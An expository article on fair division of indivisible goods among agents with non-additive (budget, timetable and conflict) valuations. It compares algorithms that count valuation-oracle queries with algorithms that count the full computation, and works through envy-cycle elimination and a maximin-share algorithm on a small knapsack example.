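# Valuation oracles and polynomial time in fair division with non-additive preferences

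## Fair division, non-additive values and the queries that reveal them

Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who value them differently. Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus began its mathematical study in the 1940s, and economists and computer scientists now work on it too. Two people can share land or a cake by an old method in which one cuts it into two parts that she values equally and the other chooses. Many things cannot be cut, and Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) gives as examples household effects after a death or divorce, time slots at a pottery studio and athletes in a sports draft.

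The usual model has n agents and m indivisible goods. A bundle is a set of goods, and an allocation splits all the goods into n bundles, one for each agent. Each agent has a valuation v, which gives her value for every bundle. The empty bundle is worth 0, and adding goods to a bundle never lowers its value.

The simplest valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. If a clock is worth 3 to an heir and a desk 5, the pair is worth 8, and with m goods, m numbers determine the value of every bundle. Real preferences are often not additive. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, describe a bidder who offers $10 for a blue shirt and $10 for a red one, but will not pay more than $10 for both. Limits on space, money or time also break additivity, and the running example is a small case of this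 kind.

### A budget of 10

Suppose an agent can use goods with a total size of at most 10, and there are four goods.

| Good | Size | Value | Value per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| b | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| c | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The four values sum to 27, but the agent cannot use all four goods. Goods a and d fit within her budget and give 13, while a with either b or c exceeds it by one unit. Goods b and c fill the budget exactly and give 14, the most she can get, so the bundle {a, b, c, d} is worth 14 to her. If she instead picks goods in order of value per unit of size, she takes a first, has no room for b or c, and adds d, for a total of only 13.

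This is a hereditary valuation. Some sets of goods are feasible (here, those of total size at most 10), every subset of a feasible set is also feasible, and values add up within a feasible set. Any other bundle is worth as much as its best feasible subset:

$$v(B) = \max_{S \subseteq B,\ S \text{ feasible}} \ \sum_{g \in S} v_g$$

where $v_g$ is the agent's value for good g. Li and Vetta (2018), in *The Fair Division of Hereditary Set Systems*, brought these valuations into fair division. Budgets are only one source of them. Goods that conflict in pairs also produce them, and so do jobs that must fit into a timetable.

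### Submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations

Researchers sort non-additive valuations into classes, and a guarantee for one class also holds for every class it contains. Lehmann and colleagues proved that three of these classes are strictly nested, with additive valuations inside all three.

Submodular valuations are the narrowest class. They have diminishing returns, meaning that a good adds at least as much to a small bundle as to a larger bundle that contains it. In symbols, $v(S \cup \{g\}) - v(S) \ge v(T \cup \{g\}) - v(T)$ whenever S is a subset of T and g lies outside T. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of radio licences for overlapping regions, where a set of licences is worth the number of people it reaches. A new licence adds only the people whom the company's other licences miss, so the value it adds cannot rise as the company acquires more licences.

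The valuation in the budget example is not submodular. Adding c to {a} gains nothing, because a and c do not fit together and a is worth more than c. Adding c to {a, b} raises the value from 9 to 14, a gain of 5, because b and c together can replace a. Li and Vetta give a similar example with three goods worth 3, 2 and 2, where the agent can use either the first good or the other two.

XOS valuations, also known as fractionally subadditive valuations, form a wider class. A valuation is XOS if some list of additive functions gives every bundle its value as the largest total that any function on the list assigns to it. Suppose there are three goods, where any one or two are worth 2 and all three are worth 3. This valuation is not submodular, since the second good adds 0 and the third adds 1. It is XOS, because four additive functions suffice. Three of these each value a different good at 2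 and the rest at 0, and the fourth values every good at 1. Hereditary valuations are always XOS, with one additive function for each feasible set that has no room for another good. In the budget example, those sets are {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}.

Subadditive valuations are the widest of the three classes, requiring only that two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values, $v(S \cup T) \le v(S) + v(T)$. Lehmann and colleagues give a subadditive valuation over three goods that is not XOS. Each good is worth 2, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. An additive function that gives 5 to the full set must give at least 10/3 to some pair, which exceeds the pair's value of 3, so no list of additive functions can represent the valuation. The example also shows that subadditivity allows some complementarity, since an agent who already holds one good gains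 1 from adding either of the others alone but 3 from adding both.

### Maximin shares and envy

When two agents want a single good, one of them gets nothing, so perfect equality is impossible. The literature uses weaker standards, which fall into two main families.

The maximin share (MMS), which Eric Budish introduced, adapts cut-and-choose. An agent imagines splitting the goods into n bundles and receiving the one she values least. Her maximin share is the most she can secure that way:

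$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \max_{(B_1,\dots,B_n)} \ \min_{j} \ v_i(B_j)$$

where the maximum runs over all splits of the goods into n bundles. Let two agents share the four goods, each with the valuation of the budget example. The split into {a, d} and {b, c} gives bundles worth 13 and 14, so the maximin share is at least 13. It cannot be 14, because only a bundle that contains both b and c reaches 14, and two bundles cannot both contain them. The maximin share is 13.

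Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) recall in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* that two agents with additive valuations can always both get their maximin shares. With three or more agents, some additive instances have no such allocation. Researchers, including Li and Sun (2026) in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, therefore look for α-MMS allocations, which give every agent at least a fraction α of her maximin share.

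The other family compares agents' bundles. An agent envies another if she values the other's bundle more than her own. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, whenever one agent envies another, the envied bundle contains a good whose removal ends the envy. It is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if the envy ends no matter which single good is removed: $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\})$ for all agents i and j and every good g in j's bundle $A_j$.

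The difference between "some" and "any" is large. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, discuss an example by Plaut and Roughgarden that works well as an inheritance. Two heirs both value a painting at 2. A lamp is worth 1 to the first heir and 0 to the second, and a rug is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Suppose the first heir takes the painting and the lamp, and the second takes the rug. The second heir has 1 and envies a bundle that she values at 2. Without the painting the bundle is worth nothing to her, so the allocation is EF1. Without the lamp it is still worth 2, so the allocation is not EFX. (The original definition of EFX tested only goods that the envious agent values, and this allocation passes that version. The stricter test, which covers every good, is the one in use here.)

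An EFX allocation can also give an agent less than her maximin share. In the budget example, one agent could receive {a, b}, worth 9 to her, while the other receives {c, d}, which the first agent values at 11. The first agent envies the second, but she values {c} alone at 7 and {d} alone at 4, so the allocation is EFX. Her bundle is still worth only about 69% of her maximin share of 13.

*EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that EF1 allocations always exist under the assumptions made here and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds them. But *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) constructs an instance with three agents, eight goods and submodular valuations in which no allocation is EFX. It is still open whether EFX allocations always exist for four or more agents with additive valuations.

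### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and approximation

Even when a fair allocation exists, an algorithm still has to find it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A number's length is its number of digits, so a budget of one million adds seven characters to the input. With m = 50 goods, an algorithm that takes m² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2^m steps needs about 10^15.

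A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. A classic example is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a capacity, given each item's size and value. Computing the value of {a, b, c, d} under a budget of 10 is a knapsack problem. Hummel (2024), in *Maximin Shares in Hereditary Set Systems*, points out that computing an agent's maximin share is also NP-hard, even for two agents with additive valuations, because it would settle whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

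Some NP-hard problems are easy to solve approximately. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) takes a problem and a tolerance ε and returns a solution worth at least 1 − ε times the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε. On the budget example with ε = 0.1, it must return a feasible set worth at least 12.6, so {a, d} is good enough. With ε = 0.05, the set must be worth at least 13.3, so only {b, c} qualifies.

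Knapsack has fast fully polynomial-time approximation schemes (FPTASs). *A Nearly Quadratic-Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2023) gives one that takes about m + (1/ε)² steps for m items, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) lower the exponent of 1/ε from 2 to 1.981 with a randomized scheme.

### Value, demand and XOS queries

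All of this assumes that the algorithm can access the agents' values. An additive valuation can be given as m numbers, one for each good. In general, though, a full table of one agent's values has 2^m entries, one for each bundle, which is 16 entries for four goods and more than a quadrillion for 50. An algorithm that reads the whole table could run in time polynomial in the table's length and still be useless for dividing 50 goods. The goal is an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and m, and such an algorithm needs another way to access the values.

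Lehmann and colleagues described two ways to give an algorithm the agents' valuations. One is to write the valuations in a fixed, compact format and measure running time against the length of that description. The other is a valuation oracle, a black box that takes a bundle and returns the agent's value for it. Each use of the oracle is a value query and counts as one step, regardless of the computation inside. *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (2026) states this convention in a typical way, saying that the oracle computes v(S) "in time O(1)", meaning in a constant number of steps, however large the bundle.

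Some algorithms use richer queries. The one in *Sublinear Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with XOS Valuations* (Barman, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two kinds. A demand query specifies a price for each good and returns a bundle that maximizes value minus price. In the budget example, if every good has a price of 4, the answer is {b, c}, which is worth 14 and costs 8, leaving 6, while {a} and {a, d} each leave 5. Polynomially many demand queries can simulate a value query, but the reverse is not true.

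An XOS query takes a bundle and returns an additive function that equals the valuation on that bundle and never exceeds it on any other. For {a, b, c, d}, the answer could be the function that puts 7 on b, 7 on c and 0 on a and d. It totals 14 on the full set, which is the set's true value, and 7 on {a, c}, where the true value is 9. The function therefore shows which goods the bundle's value comes from, as well as the value itself.

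### Two meanings of "polynomial time"

The two forms of access lead to two different claims, and authors use the same words for both.

An algorithm is polynomial time given an oracle if it makes polynomially many queries and takes polynomially many other steps, not counting the work of answering the queries. Li and Vetta state their result in these terms. Given a valuation oracle for each agent, their algorithm makes a number of queries polynomial in m and does polynomial computation on the answers.

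An algorithm is polynomial time from the written input if its total number of steps, including those needed to compute values, is polynomial in the length of a finite description of the preferences. The description might be a list of sizes and values, a graph, a circuit or, as Goldberg, Høgh and Hollender (2023) mention in *The Frontier of Intractability for EFX with Two Agents*, "a few lines of code". In the budget example, the description is nine numbers: the budget, four sizes and four values. With 50 goods it would be 101 numbers, compared with the quadrillion entries of the table. A claim of this kind applies only to agents whose preferences fit the format.

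A small procedure from Hummel's paper shows how much the two counts can differ. It finds, inside a bundle, a feasible set worth as much as the whole bundle. It goes through the goods one at a time and discards each good whose removal leaves the value unchanged. For example, suppose the oracle values {a, b, c, d} at 14. The value is still 14 without a, so the procedure discards a. Removing b from {b, c, d} would lower the value to 11, so b stays, and c stays because removing it would also lower the value. The remaining pair is worth 14 without d, so the procedure discards d. It ends with {b, c} after five queries, and for m goods it needs m + 1.

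With an oracle, this procedure takes very little computation. Without one, finding each answer from the written input means solving a knapsack problem. The first answer, 14, is already the optimum for all four goods, so the oracle has solved the main knapsack problem before the procedure discards anything. A person can solve the four-good case on paper, but with hundreds of goods and long numbers, no known algorithm always finds the exact answer in polynomial time, even though the procedure still makes only m + 1 queries.

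## The case for assuming a valuation oracle

We have good reason to assume a valuation oracle, even though counting a knapsack problem as a single step may seem to hide the hard part. The first reason is that many valuations have no short written form from which anyone could compute values.

### Preferences too long to write down

Li and Vetta make this point for hereditary valuations by counting set systems. If the number of goods m is even, any collection of bundles that each contain exactly half the goods, together with all their subsets, forms the feasible sets of a hereditary set system. Different collections give different systems. Four goods have 6 bundles of size two, which give 2⁶ = 64 systems. For m goods there are $\binom{m}{m/2}$ half-size bundles, so there are at least $2^{\binom{m}{m/2}}$ systems.

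Fewer than $2^k$ descriptions are shorter than $k$ bits, so in any format some systems need at least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits. For 50 goods, that is about 126 trillion bits, or 16 terabytes. A cleverer encoding helps only a small fraction of systems, since fewer than one in 500,000 can have a description at least 20 bits shorter than this.

Real heirs may not have preferences like these. Nine numbers describe the agent in the budget example, and a person whose preferences filled 16 terabytes could hardly know them. But the count rules out a short format that fits everyone, so an algorithm that reads short descriptions has to exclude some agents. The non-profit website Spliddit, which divides goods for the public, accepts only additive valuations. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, attribute this restriction to how little each user then has to report.

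An algorithm that uses only value queries does not have to exclude anyone for this reason. The same code works for a budget, for goods that conflict in pairs and for a timetable, and only the procedure that answers the queries changes. That procedure can be fast. Suppose an agent can use at most two paintings, one piano and five chairs. She values a bundle at the total value of her two favourite paintings, her favourite piano and her five favourite chairs in it, which a computer can find by sorting. For agents like her, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time given an oracle also runs in polynomial time from the written input, with no new proof.

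The oracle's answers can also come from a person's judgment rather than a computation. The largest Spliddit case mentioned in *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2021) had ten siblings and roughly 1,400 goods, and the siblings prepared a spreadsheet with their value for each good. An heir who can say what a pile of furniture is worth to her serves as an oracle, even if she could not write down the rule behind her answer.

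Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, argue that asking people for numerical values can demand too much, because a number may expose private information and people find it easier to say which of two bundles they prefer. Their algorithm uses only such comparisons, following the model that Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*. Two value queries can replace one comparison, so results in the comparison model carry over to valuation oracles. How easily a person can answer also depends on the bundle. Oh and colleagues note that their fastest algorithms put the goods in a line, in any order the agents like, and query the values of only a few unbroken stretches of it. Valuing 700 goods scattered along the line would be much more cumbersome.

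Counting queries also helps in proving impossibility results. Proving that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm would require proving that P ≠ NP, but proving a lower bound on queries does not. Oh and colleagues give a simple case in which two agents share one valuation, every larger bundle is worth more than every smaller one, and the algorithm must decide whether an envy-free allocation exists. An allocation is then envy-free only if both agents get the same number of goods and their bundles have equal value. Until the algorithm has queried a half-size bundle, it cannot tell whether that bundle is worth the same as its complement. In the worst case it must query all $\binom{m}{m/2}$ of them, which is again 126 trillion for 50 goods. In *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Lipton, Markakis and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on the queries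 needed to find an allocation with the least possible envy, and they stress that it is unconditional.

### Envy-cycle elimination

The same 2004 paper by Lipton and colleagues gives an algorithm that shows what the convention makes possible. They designed it to bound envy by the most that any single good can add to an agent's value. It also guarantees EF1, which had not yet been defined. It works for all monotone valuations, the class considered here, and not only for submodular, XOS or subadditive ones.

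The algorithm allocates the goods one at a time. Before each good, it draws an envy graph with a node for each agent and an arrow from i to j if i envies j. If the arrows form a cycle, each agent on it takes the bundle of the agent she points to. The algorithm repeats this until no cycle is left, then gives the next good to an agent with no arrow pointing at her. Such an agent must exist, because otherwise one could follow arrows backwards forever, which in a finite graph requires a cycle.

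Suppose two agents share the four goods of the budget example, but the second has a budget of only 5. She can use b, c or d, but only one of them, and she cannot use a.

1. Nobody has anything yet, so the first good can go to either agent. Say a goes to the second agent. The first agent now envies her, so b goes to the first.
2. The first agent has 7 and would rather have a, which is worth 9 to her. The second has nothing she can use and would rather have b. This is a cycle, and they swap.
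3. Nobody envies anybody. Say c goes to the first agent. There is still no envy, and d can go to her as well.

The first agent ends with {a, c, d}, worth 13 to her. The second has b, worth 7, and no bundle would give her more.

Dupré la Tour and Igarashi (2026), in *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries*, give a short argument that the swapping must end. Between the allocation of one good and the next, the n bundles change owners but not contents. An agent's rank is the number of bundles she values strictly less than her own. The ranks sum to at most n(n − 1), and each exchange raises the ranks of at least two agents by at least 1 each, so at most n(n − 1)/2 exchanges can occur before the next good, or 45 for ten agents. Lipton and colleagues count arrows instead, which gives a better bound over the whole run. Each new good adds at most n arrows and each exchange removes at least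 one, so there are at most about nm exchanges and n³m steps.

The proof of EF1 is just as short. Nobody envied a bundle just before it received its last good. Since then, no agent's value for the bundle she holds has fallen, because exchanges raise it and extra goods cannot lower it. So if that last good were removed, nobody would envy the bundle at the end either.

As for the queries, Oh and colleagues showed that on the order of nm are enough. A new good changes one bundle, so each of the n agents answers one new query, and exchanges need no queries because they create no new bundles. For the ten siblings and 1,400 goods, that makes 14,000 queries. A full table of one sibling's values would have more than 10⁴²¹ entries. (EFX allows nothing comparable, since Plaut and Roughgarden proved that it can take exponentially many queries even for two agents with the same submodular valuation.)

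### EF1 with fewer queries

If the siblings' valuations are additive, 14,000 queries are no fewer than it takes to learn the valuations completely, because they consist of ten lists of 1,400 numbers. Oh and colleagues therefore asked how few queries are enough when there are many goods and few agents.

The algorithm for two agents adapts cut-and-choose. It arranges the goods in a line and finds the rightmost good g for which the first agent values everything to the left of g at no more than g together with everything to its right. It then adds g to whichever side she values less, and the second agent chooses a side. Whichever side she is left with, the first agent is envy-free up to one good, because she values the side with g at least as much as the other side, but no more than the other side once g is removed. Moving g to the right never lowers the value of the left side or raises that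 of the right, so the algorithm can find g by binary search. With 1,400 goods, this takes 26 queries, two for each of the 11 search steps and four at the end.

If both agents have the budget of 10 and the line runs a, b, c, d, the search stops at c. The first agent values {a, b} at 9 and {d} at 4, so c goes with d. The second agent takes {c, d} and the first keeps {a, b}, which is the EFX allocation from the earlier example.

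This method doesn't require additive valuations, and with more work Oh and colleagues extended it to three agents. They did not extend it to four, and thought there might be no logarithmic bound in that case. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues obtained bounds for any number of agents, as did Dupré la Tour and Igarashi, but both results apply only to additive valuations. The table omits constant factors.

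| Agents | Valuations | Queries for EF1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any monotone | nm | Oh and colleagues |
| Any number | Monotone, at most k different values per agent | n³k log m | Oh and colleagues |
| 2 | Any monotone | log m | Oh and colleagues |
| 3 | Any monotone | (log m)² | Oh and colleagues |
| 3 | Additive only | log m | Oh and colleagues |
| Any number | Additive only | n⁵(log m)² | Dupré la Tour and Igarashi |
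| Any number | Additive only | n⁸ log m, comparisons only | Lin and colleagues |

The second row fits agents who can give only a few answers, such as "very interested", "somewhat interested" and "not interested". For four or more agents with unrestricted non-additive valuations, the general bound is still nm. No deterministic algorithm can do better than about n log m when m is large compared with n, even if each agent values only two goods.

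Dupré la Tour and Igarashi's method relies on additivity. It first splits most of the goods into n bundles that every agent values exactly equally, cutting up to n(n − 1) goods into fractions. It then removes the cut goods and allocates them whole by envy-cycle elimination. To balance the bundles, it moves fractions of large blocks of goods among them, querying only the value of each block. This works because the values of blocks add up, which they do not for an agent with a budget.

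These bounds help only when m is very large. With ten agents, and ignoring constants, n⁵(log m)² drops below nm only at around five million goods. An algorithm that makes few queries can also still take a long time to run. Lin and colleagues' query bound grows more slowly with m, but Dupré la Tour and Igarashi estimate that a direct implementation of that algorithm would take time $m^{O(n)}$, so the exponent grows with the number of agents. Their own algorithm runs in time polynomial in both n and m, not counting the oracle's computation.

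### Giving out the smallest sufficient bundle

EF1 does not guarantee maximin shares, which Li and Vetta's algorithm is designed to target directly. In their model, all agents have the same feasible sets, but each has her own values for the goods. The best earlier guarantee for such agents was 1/5 of the maximin share, from a result for all XOS valuations.

The algorithm starts with each agent's values rescaled so that her maximin share is 1, and with a fixed target α. At each step, it finds a bundle with the fewest goods that is worth at least α to some remaining agent, gives it to her and removes her from the process. It therefore tries single goods first, then pairs, then triples, and so on. Goods left at the end can go to anyone.

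With α = 1/3, every agent gets a bundle. To see why, suppose that agent i gets none. Her maximin partition has n parts, and each part contains a feasible set worth at least 1 to her.

Each agent who left with a single good took it from at most one of i's n parts, so at least as many untouched parts remain as there are agents. The argument can start again with those agents and parts. From here on, n is the number of remaining agents, and no single good is worth 1/3 to any of them.

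Every later bundle S has τ ≥ 2 goods. It must be feasible, since otherwise a smaller feasible subset would have had the same value for the recipient and the algorithm would have given that out earlier. How much can i lose when S goes to somebody else? Less than

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\,\alpha .$$

If S were worth this much to i, she could drop her least-valued good from it and still have τ − 1 goods worth at least α. The algorithm would have found that smaller bundle in the previous phase, while she was still waiting. This step uses the shared feasible sets, because S must be feasible for i as well as for its recipient. Since τ is at least 2, the loss is less than 2α = 2/3.

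At most n − 1 bundles go to other agents. The feasible sets in i's partition were worth at least n to her in total, so what remains of them is worth more than

$$n - \tfrac{2}{3}(n-1) > \tfrac{n}{3}.$$

Some part therefore still holds goods worth more than 1/3 to her. These goods are a subset of a feasible set, so they are feasible too. The algorithm would then not have stopped, which is a contradiction, so no such i exists.

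The proof is loose mainly in how it handles pairs. Agent i can lose almost 2α to a pair, but less than 1.5α to a triple and less than 4α/3 to a larger bundle. Li and Vetta's refined proof draws a graph whose nodes are the parts of i's partition, with an edge for each pair given away that joins the two parts its goods came from. There are fewer edges than nodes, so some parts lost at most one good to pairs, and the proof concentrates on these. It also uses the fact that once a part has less than α left, further losses from it do no harm. More careful accounting of this kind raises the guarantee to 11/30, or about 0.367.

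This is nearly the most the algorithm can achieve. Li and Vetta constructed an instance in which, for any target above 40/107 (about 0.374), the algorithm can serve 329 of every 330 agents and leave the last with goods worth less than the target. The only feasibility constraint in that instance is a cap on the number of goods from each of six classes, as with the paintings and chairs, so values are easy to compute. The limit comes from the order in which the algorithm gives out bundles, so a better oracle would not remove it. Hummel later reached 2/5 for hereditary valuations.

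### Making the algorithm polynomial given an oracle

As described, the algorithm takes exponential time even if each query takes no time. To look for a sufficient bundle of 25 goods among 50, it might have to try all 126 trillion bundles of that size. It also uses the agents' maximin shares, which are NP-hard to compute. Li and Vetta changed the algorithm in two ways.

The first change is to find large bundles by deleting goods instead of searching for the smallest bundle. The algorithm still checks every individual good, pair and triple, which takes on the order of nm³ queries. Then, if some remaining agent values all the remaining goods at α or more, it deletes goods one at a time, as long as at least one agent still values the rest at α or more. When no further deletion is possible, it gives the bundle to the agent who values it most. Another bundle might well contain fewer goods, but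 the proof requires only that removing any good would leave a bundle worth less than α to everyone, which deletion ensures. Each bundle takes at most on the order of nm² queries, since there are at most m deletions and each one tests at most m goods on n agents.

The algorithm estimates each agent's maximin share, starting too high. Suppose an agent's nth most valuable good is worth w to her. Her maximin share is at least w, because she could put her n best goods in different bundles. It is also at most mw. Only n − 1 goods come before the nth, so in any partition some bundle contains none of them, and that bundle holds at most m goods worth at most w each. The algorithm starts her estimate at mw and sets each agent's target at 11/30 of her estimate. If some agents get nothing, it multiplies their estimates by 1 − δ, for a small fixed δ, and runs again with the lower estimates.

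This works because the proof above uses only one agent's own partition, so the guarantee holds for her even if the other agents' targets are too high. Any agent whose estimate is at or below her true maximin share gets a bundle. An agent who gets nothing must have an estimate above her share, so one more cut cannot take it below 1 − δ times the share. When everyone has a bundle, each agent has at least (1 − δ) · 11/30 of her maximin share, or 0.363 if δ is 0.01.

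The number of runs is modest. Each estimate starts at most a factor of m too high, so it needs at most about ln m / δ cuts, and every unsuccessful run cuts at least one estimate. For fixed δ, the number of runs is therefore at most a constant times n ln m, or O(n ln m). With ten agents, 50 goods and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 3,900 runs. Each run makes on the order of nm³ queries, so the total is on the order of n²m³ ln m. The algorithm actually needs fewer, because the values do not change between runs and it can store the answers about small bundles. With ten agents and 50 goods, there are about 209,000 queries about small bundles.

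Li and Vetta's algorithm would require each of the ten siblings to value every triple of goods, and 1,400 goods form about 456 million triples. A person could not answer that many questions from judgement, so the oracle has to be a program unless there are very few goods. With envy-cycle elimination, each sibling would answer 1,400 questions, which a patient person could do.

### The algorithm on the budget example

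Suppose two agents share the four goods, each with the budget of 10 and a maximin share of 13. The second most valuable good is worth 7, so both estimates start at 4 × 7 = 28, more than twice the true share. The target is 11/30 of 28, or about 10.27.

No single good reaches 10.27, since the most valuable one, a, is worth 9. Among the pairs, {a, d} is worth 13, {b, c} is worth 14, and {b, d} and {c, d} are worth 11 each. If the search finds {a, d} first, the other agent gets {b, c}, the algorithm stops after one run, and both agents receive at least their full maximin share.

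The search may try the options in a less favorable order. Suppose it always tries {b, d} before the other pairs and the first agent before the second, and let δ be 0.1.

| Run | First agent's target | Second agent's target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.27 | 10.27 | The first gets {b, d}. The rest, {a, c}, is worth 9, so the second gets nothing. |
| 2 | 10.27 | 9.24 | The same, since 9 is still too little. |
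| 3 | 10.27 | 8.32 | Good a alone is now enough for the second, who gets it. The first gets {b, d}. |

If the leftover good c goes to the first agent, her bundle {b, c, d} is worth 14 to her. The second agent's bundle is worth 9 to her, which is 69% of her maximin share, while the guarantee for this δ is only 33%. The final estimate of her maximin share is 22.68, still far above the true value of 13. The algorithm only lowers the targets until everyone has a bundle, without ever computing a maximin share.

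## The case for counting the cost of computing each value

In many divisions, nobody knows what a set of items is worth to someone until a program has computed it. *Fair Allocation with Interval Scheduling Constraints* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2021) describes a clerk in a university's student affairs office who divides part-time jobs among students. Each job has a length and a window in which it must be done. For example, a one-hour mathematics tutorial might have to take place between 8 and 11 on the morning of June 26. A student can say how much she would like each job, but the value to her of 60 jobs together depends on which of them fit into one timetable, and she can't know that without working the timetable out. The clerk has only the job times and the students' ratings, and must compute the value of any set of jobs from those.

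If that file is the input, there is a strong case for measuring running time against the file's length and counting the time spent computing values, as for any other program.

### Budgets, timetables and conflicts

The budget preference in the running example is the simplest of this kind, and computing even one of its values exactly is NP-hard. Suppose we have a list of whole numbers with an even total. We create a good for each number, with that number as both its size and its value, and set the budget to half the total. No feasible set is worth more than the budget, and the full bundle is worth the budget exactly when some of the numbers add up to half the total. For 3, 5, 7 and 9, the budget is 12 and so is the value, because 3 + 9 = 12. For 3, 5, 7 and 11, the budget is 13, but the best feasible set is worth only 12. Computing the value therefore tells us whether the list can be split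 into two parts with equal sums, the same NP-hard problem that makes maximin shares hard to compute.

In the clerk's problem, a set of jobs is feasible if one student can do all of them without overlap, each inside its window. A bundle is worth as much as its best feasible subset, so this valuation is also hereditary. If all the jobs share one window, their lengths act as sizes and the window's length acts as the budget, so knapsack is a special case. The clerk's problem also includes packing problems that stay NP-hard even when all the numbers are short and every job is worth 1. For example, suppose jobs with fixed times cut the week into gaps of 100 minutes, and the total length of the flexible jobs equals that of the gaps. Then everything fits only if the flexible jobs split into groups of exactly 100 minutes each.

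The third kind of preference involves goods that conflict in pairs. Hummel and Hetland (2021), in *Fair Allocation of Conflicting Items*, give the examples of conference sessions that overlap in time and administrative posts where the holder of one approves proposals from the holder of the other. A conflict graph has a node for each good and an edge between any two that conflict. (Jobs with flexible times can't be represented this way. Li and colleagues point out that three one-hour tutorials don't fit between 9 and 11, although any two of them do.) A bundle is worth as much as its most valuable conflict-free subset, called a maximum-weight independent set. *Fair Allocation Algorithms for Indivisible Items under Structured Conflict Constraints* (2023) notes that with a single agent, dividing conflicting goods is the problem of finding this set, which is NP-hard even with short numbers.

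Suppose each clause of a logical formula requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x or y or not z". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-hard. We can turn the formula into a set of goods by creating one good, worth 1, for each condition in each clause. Two goods conflict if they come from the same clause or represent opposite conditions, such as "z" and "not z". A bundle is worth the size of its largest conflict-free subset, which contains at most one good per clause and no opposite conditions. The value of the full bundle therefore equals the number of clauses exactly when some choice satisfies the whole formula, so computing that value is NP-hard.

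### 360,500 cheap queries and one expensive one

A query count can leave out most of the computation, as it does for Li and Vetta's algorithm. The algorithm begins by checking every good, every pair and every triple. With 60 goods, that makes 36,050 checks (60 goods, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples), so ten agents may have to answer 360,500 queries in total.

All of these are quick to compute. A triple has eight subsets, and to test one, a program adds up at most three sizes, tries at most six orders of the jobs, or looks up at most three conflicts. Checking every subset of every small bundle for all ten agents takes about 2.8 million tests, or about three milliseconds at a billion tests a second.

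Next, the algorithm queries the whole remaining set, which is all 60 goods if no small bundle was enough for anybody. That set has 2⁶⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁸, and searching them all at the same speed takes 36 years. The query count records this search as a single query, number 360,501. The algorithm then makes more such queries as it deletes goods, on bundles of 59, 58 and so on.

In practice, a well-known shortcut for budgets replaces this search. It splits the 60 goods into two halves, lists the billion or so subsets of each half, sorts the two lists and looks for the best match between them, which takes minutes instead of decades. But with 120 goods, each half has 2⁶⁰ subsets and the computation is again impractical, while the number of queries about small bundles has grown only eightfold. For budgets with long numbers, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

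The amount of computation a query count omits also depends on the algorithm. Envy-cycle elimination makes about 600 queries for ten agents and 60 goods. If the goods are split evenly, each bundle has at most six goods, and answering a query requires searching at most 64 subsets. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee an even split, and with 1,400 goods, even bundles would contain 140 goods each, so a search could involve up to 2^140 subsets.

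### The knapsack table and long numbers

Textbooks solve knapsack with a table, and it is natural to ask why that doesn't settle the budget case. The table has a row for each good and a column for each capacity from 0 up to the budget. Each entry gives the best value that the goods so far can reach within that capacity. To fill in an entry, the program either skips the new good and copies the entry above, or takes the good, adds its value to the best value for the remaining capacity in the row above, and keeps the larger result:

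$$T(k, c) = \max\{\,T(k-1, c),\ T(k-1, c - s_k) + v_k\,\}$$

where $s_k$ and $v_k$ are the size and value of the kth good, and the second option applies only if $s_k \le c$. Here is the table for the running example, with equal columns merged.

| Goods so far | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
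| a, b, c, d | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

The last entry is 14, the value of the full bundle. Without merging, the table has 44 entries. In general, the number of entries is about m times the budget.

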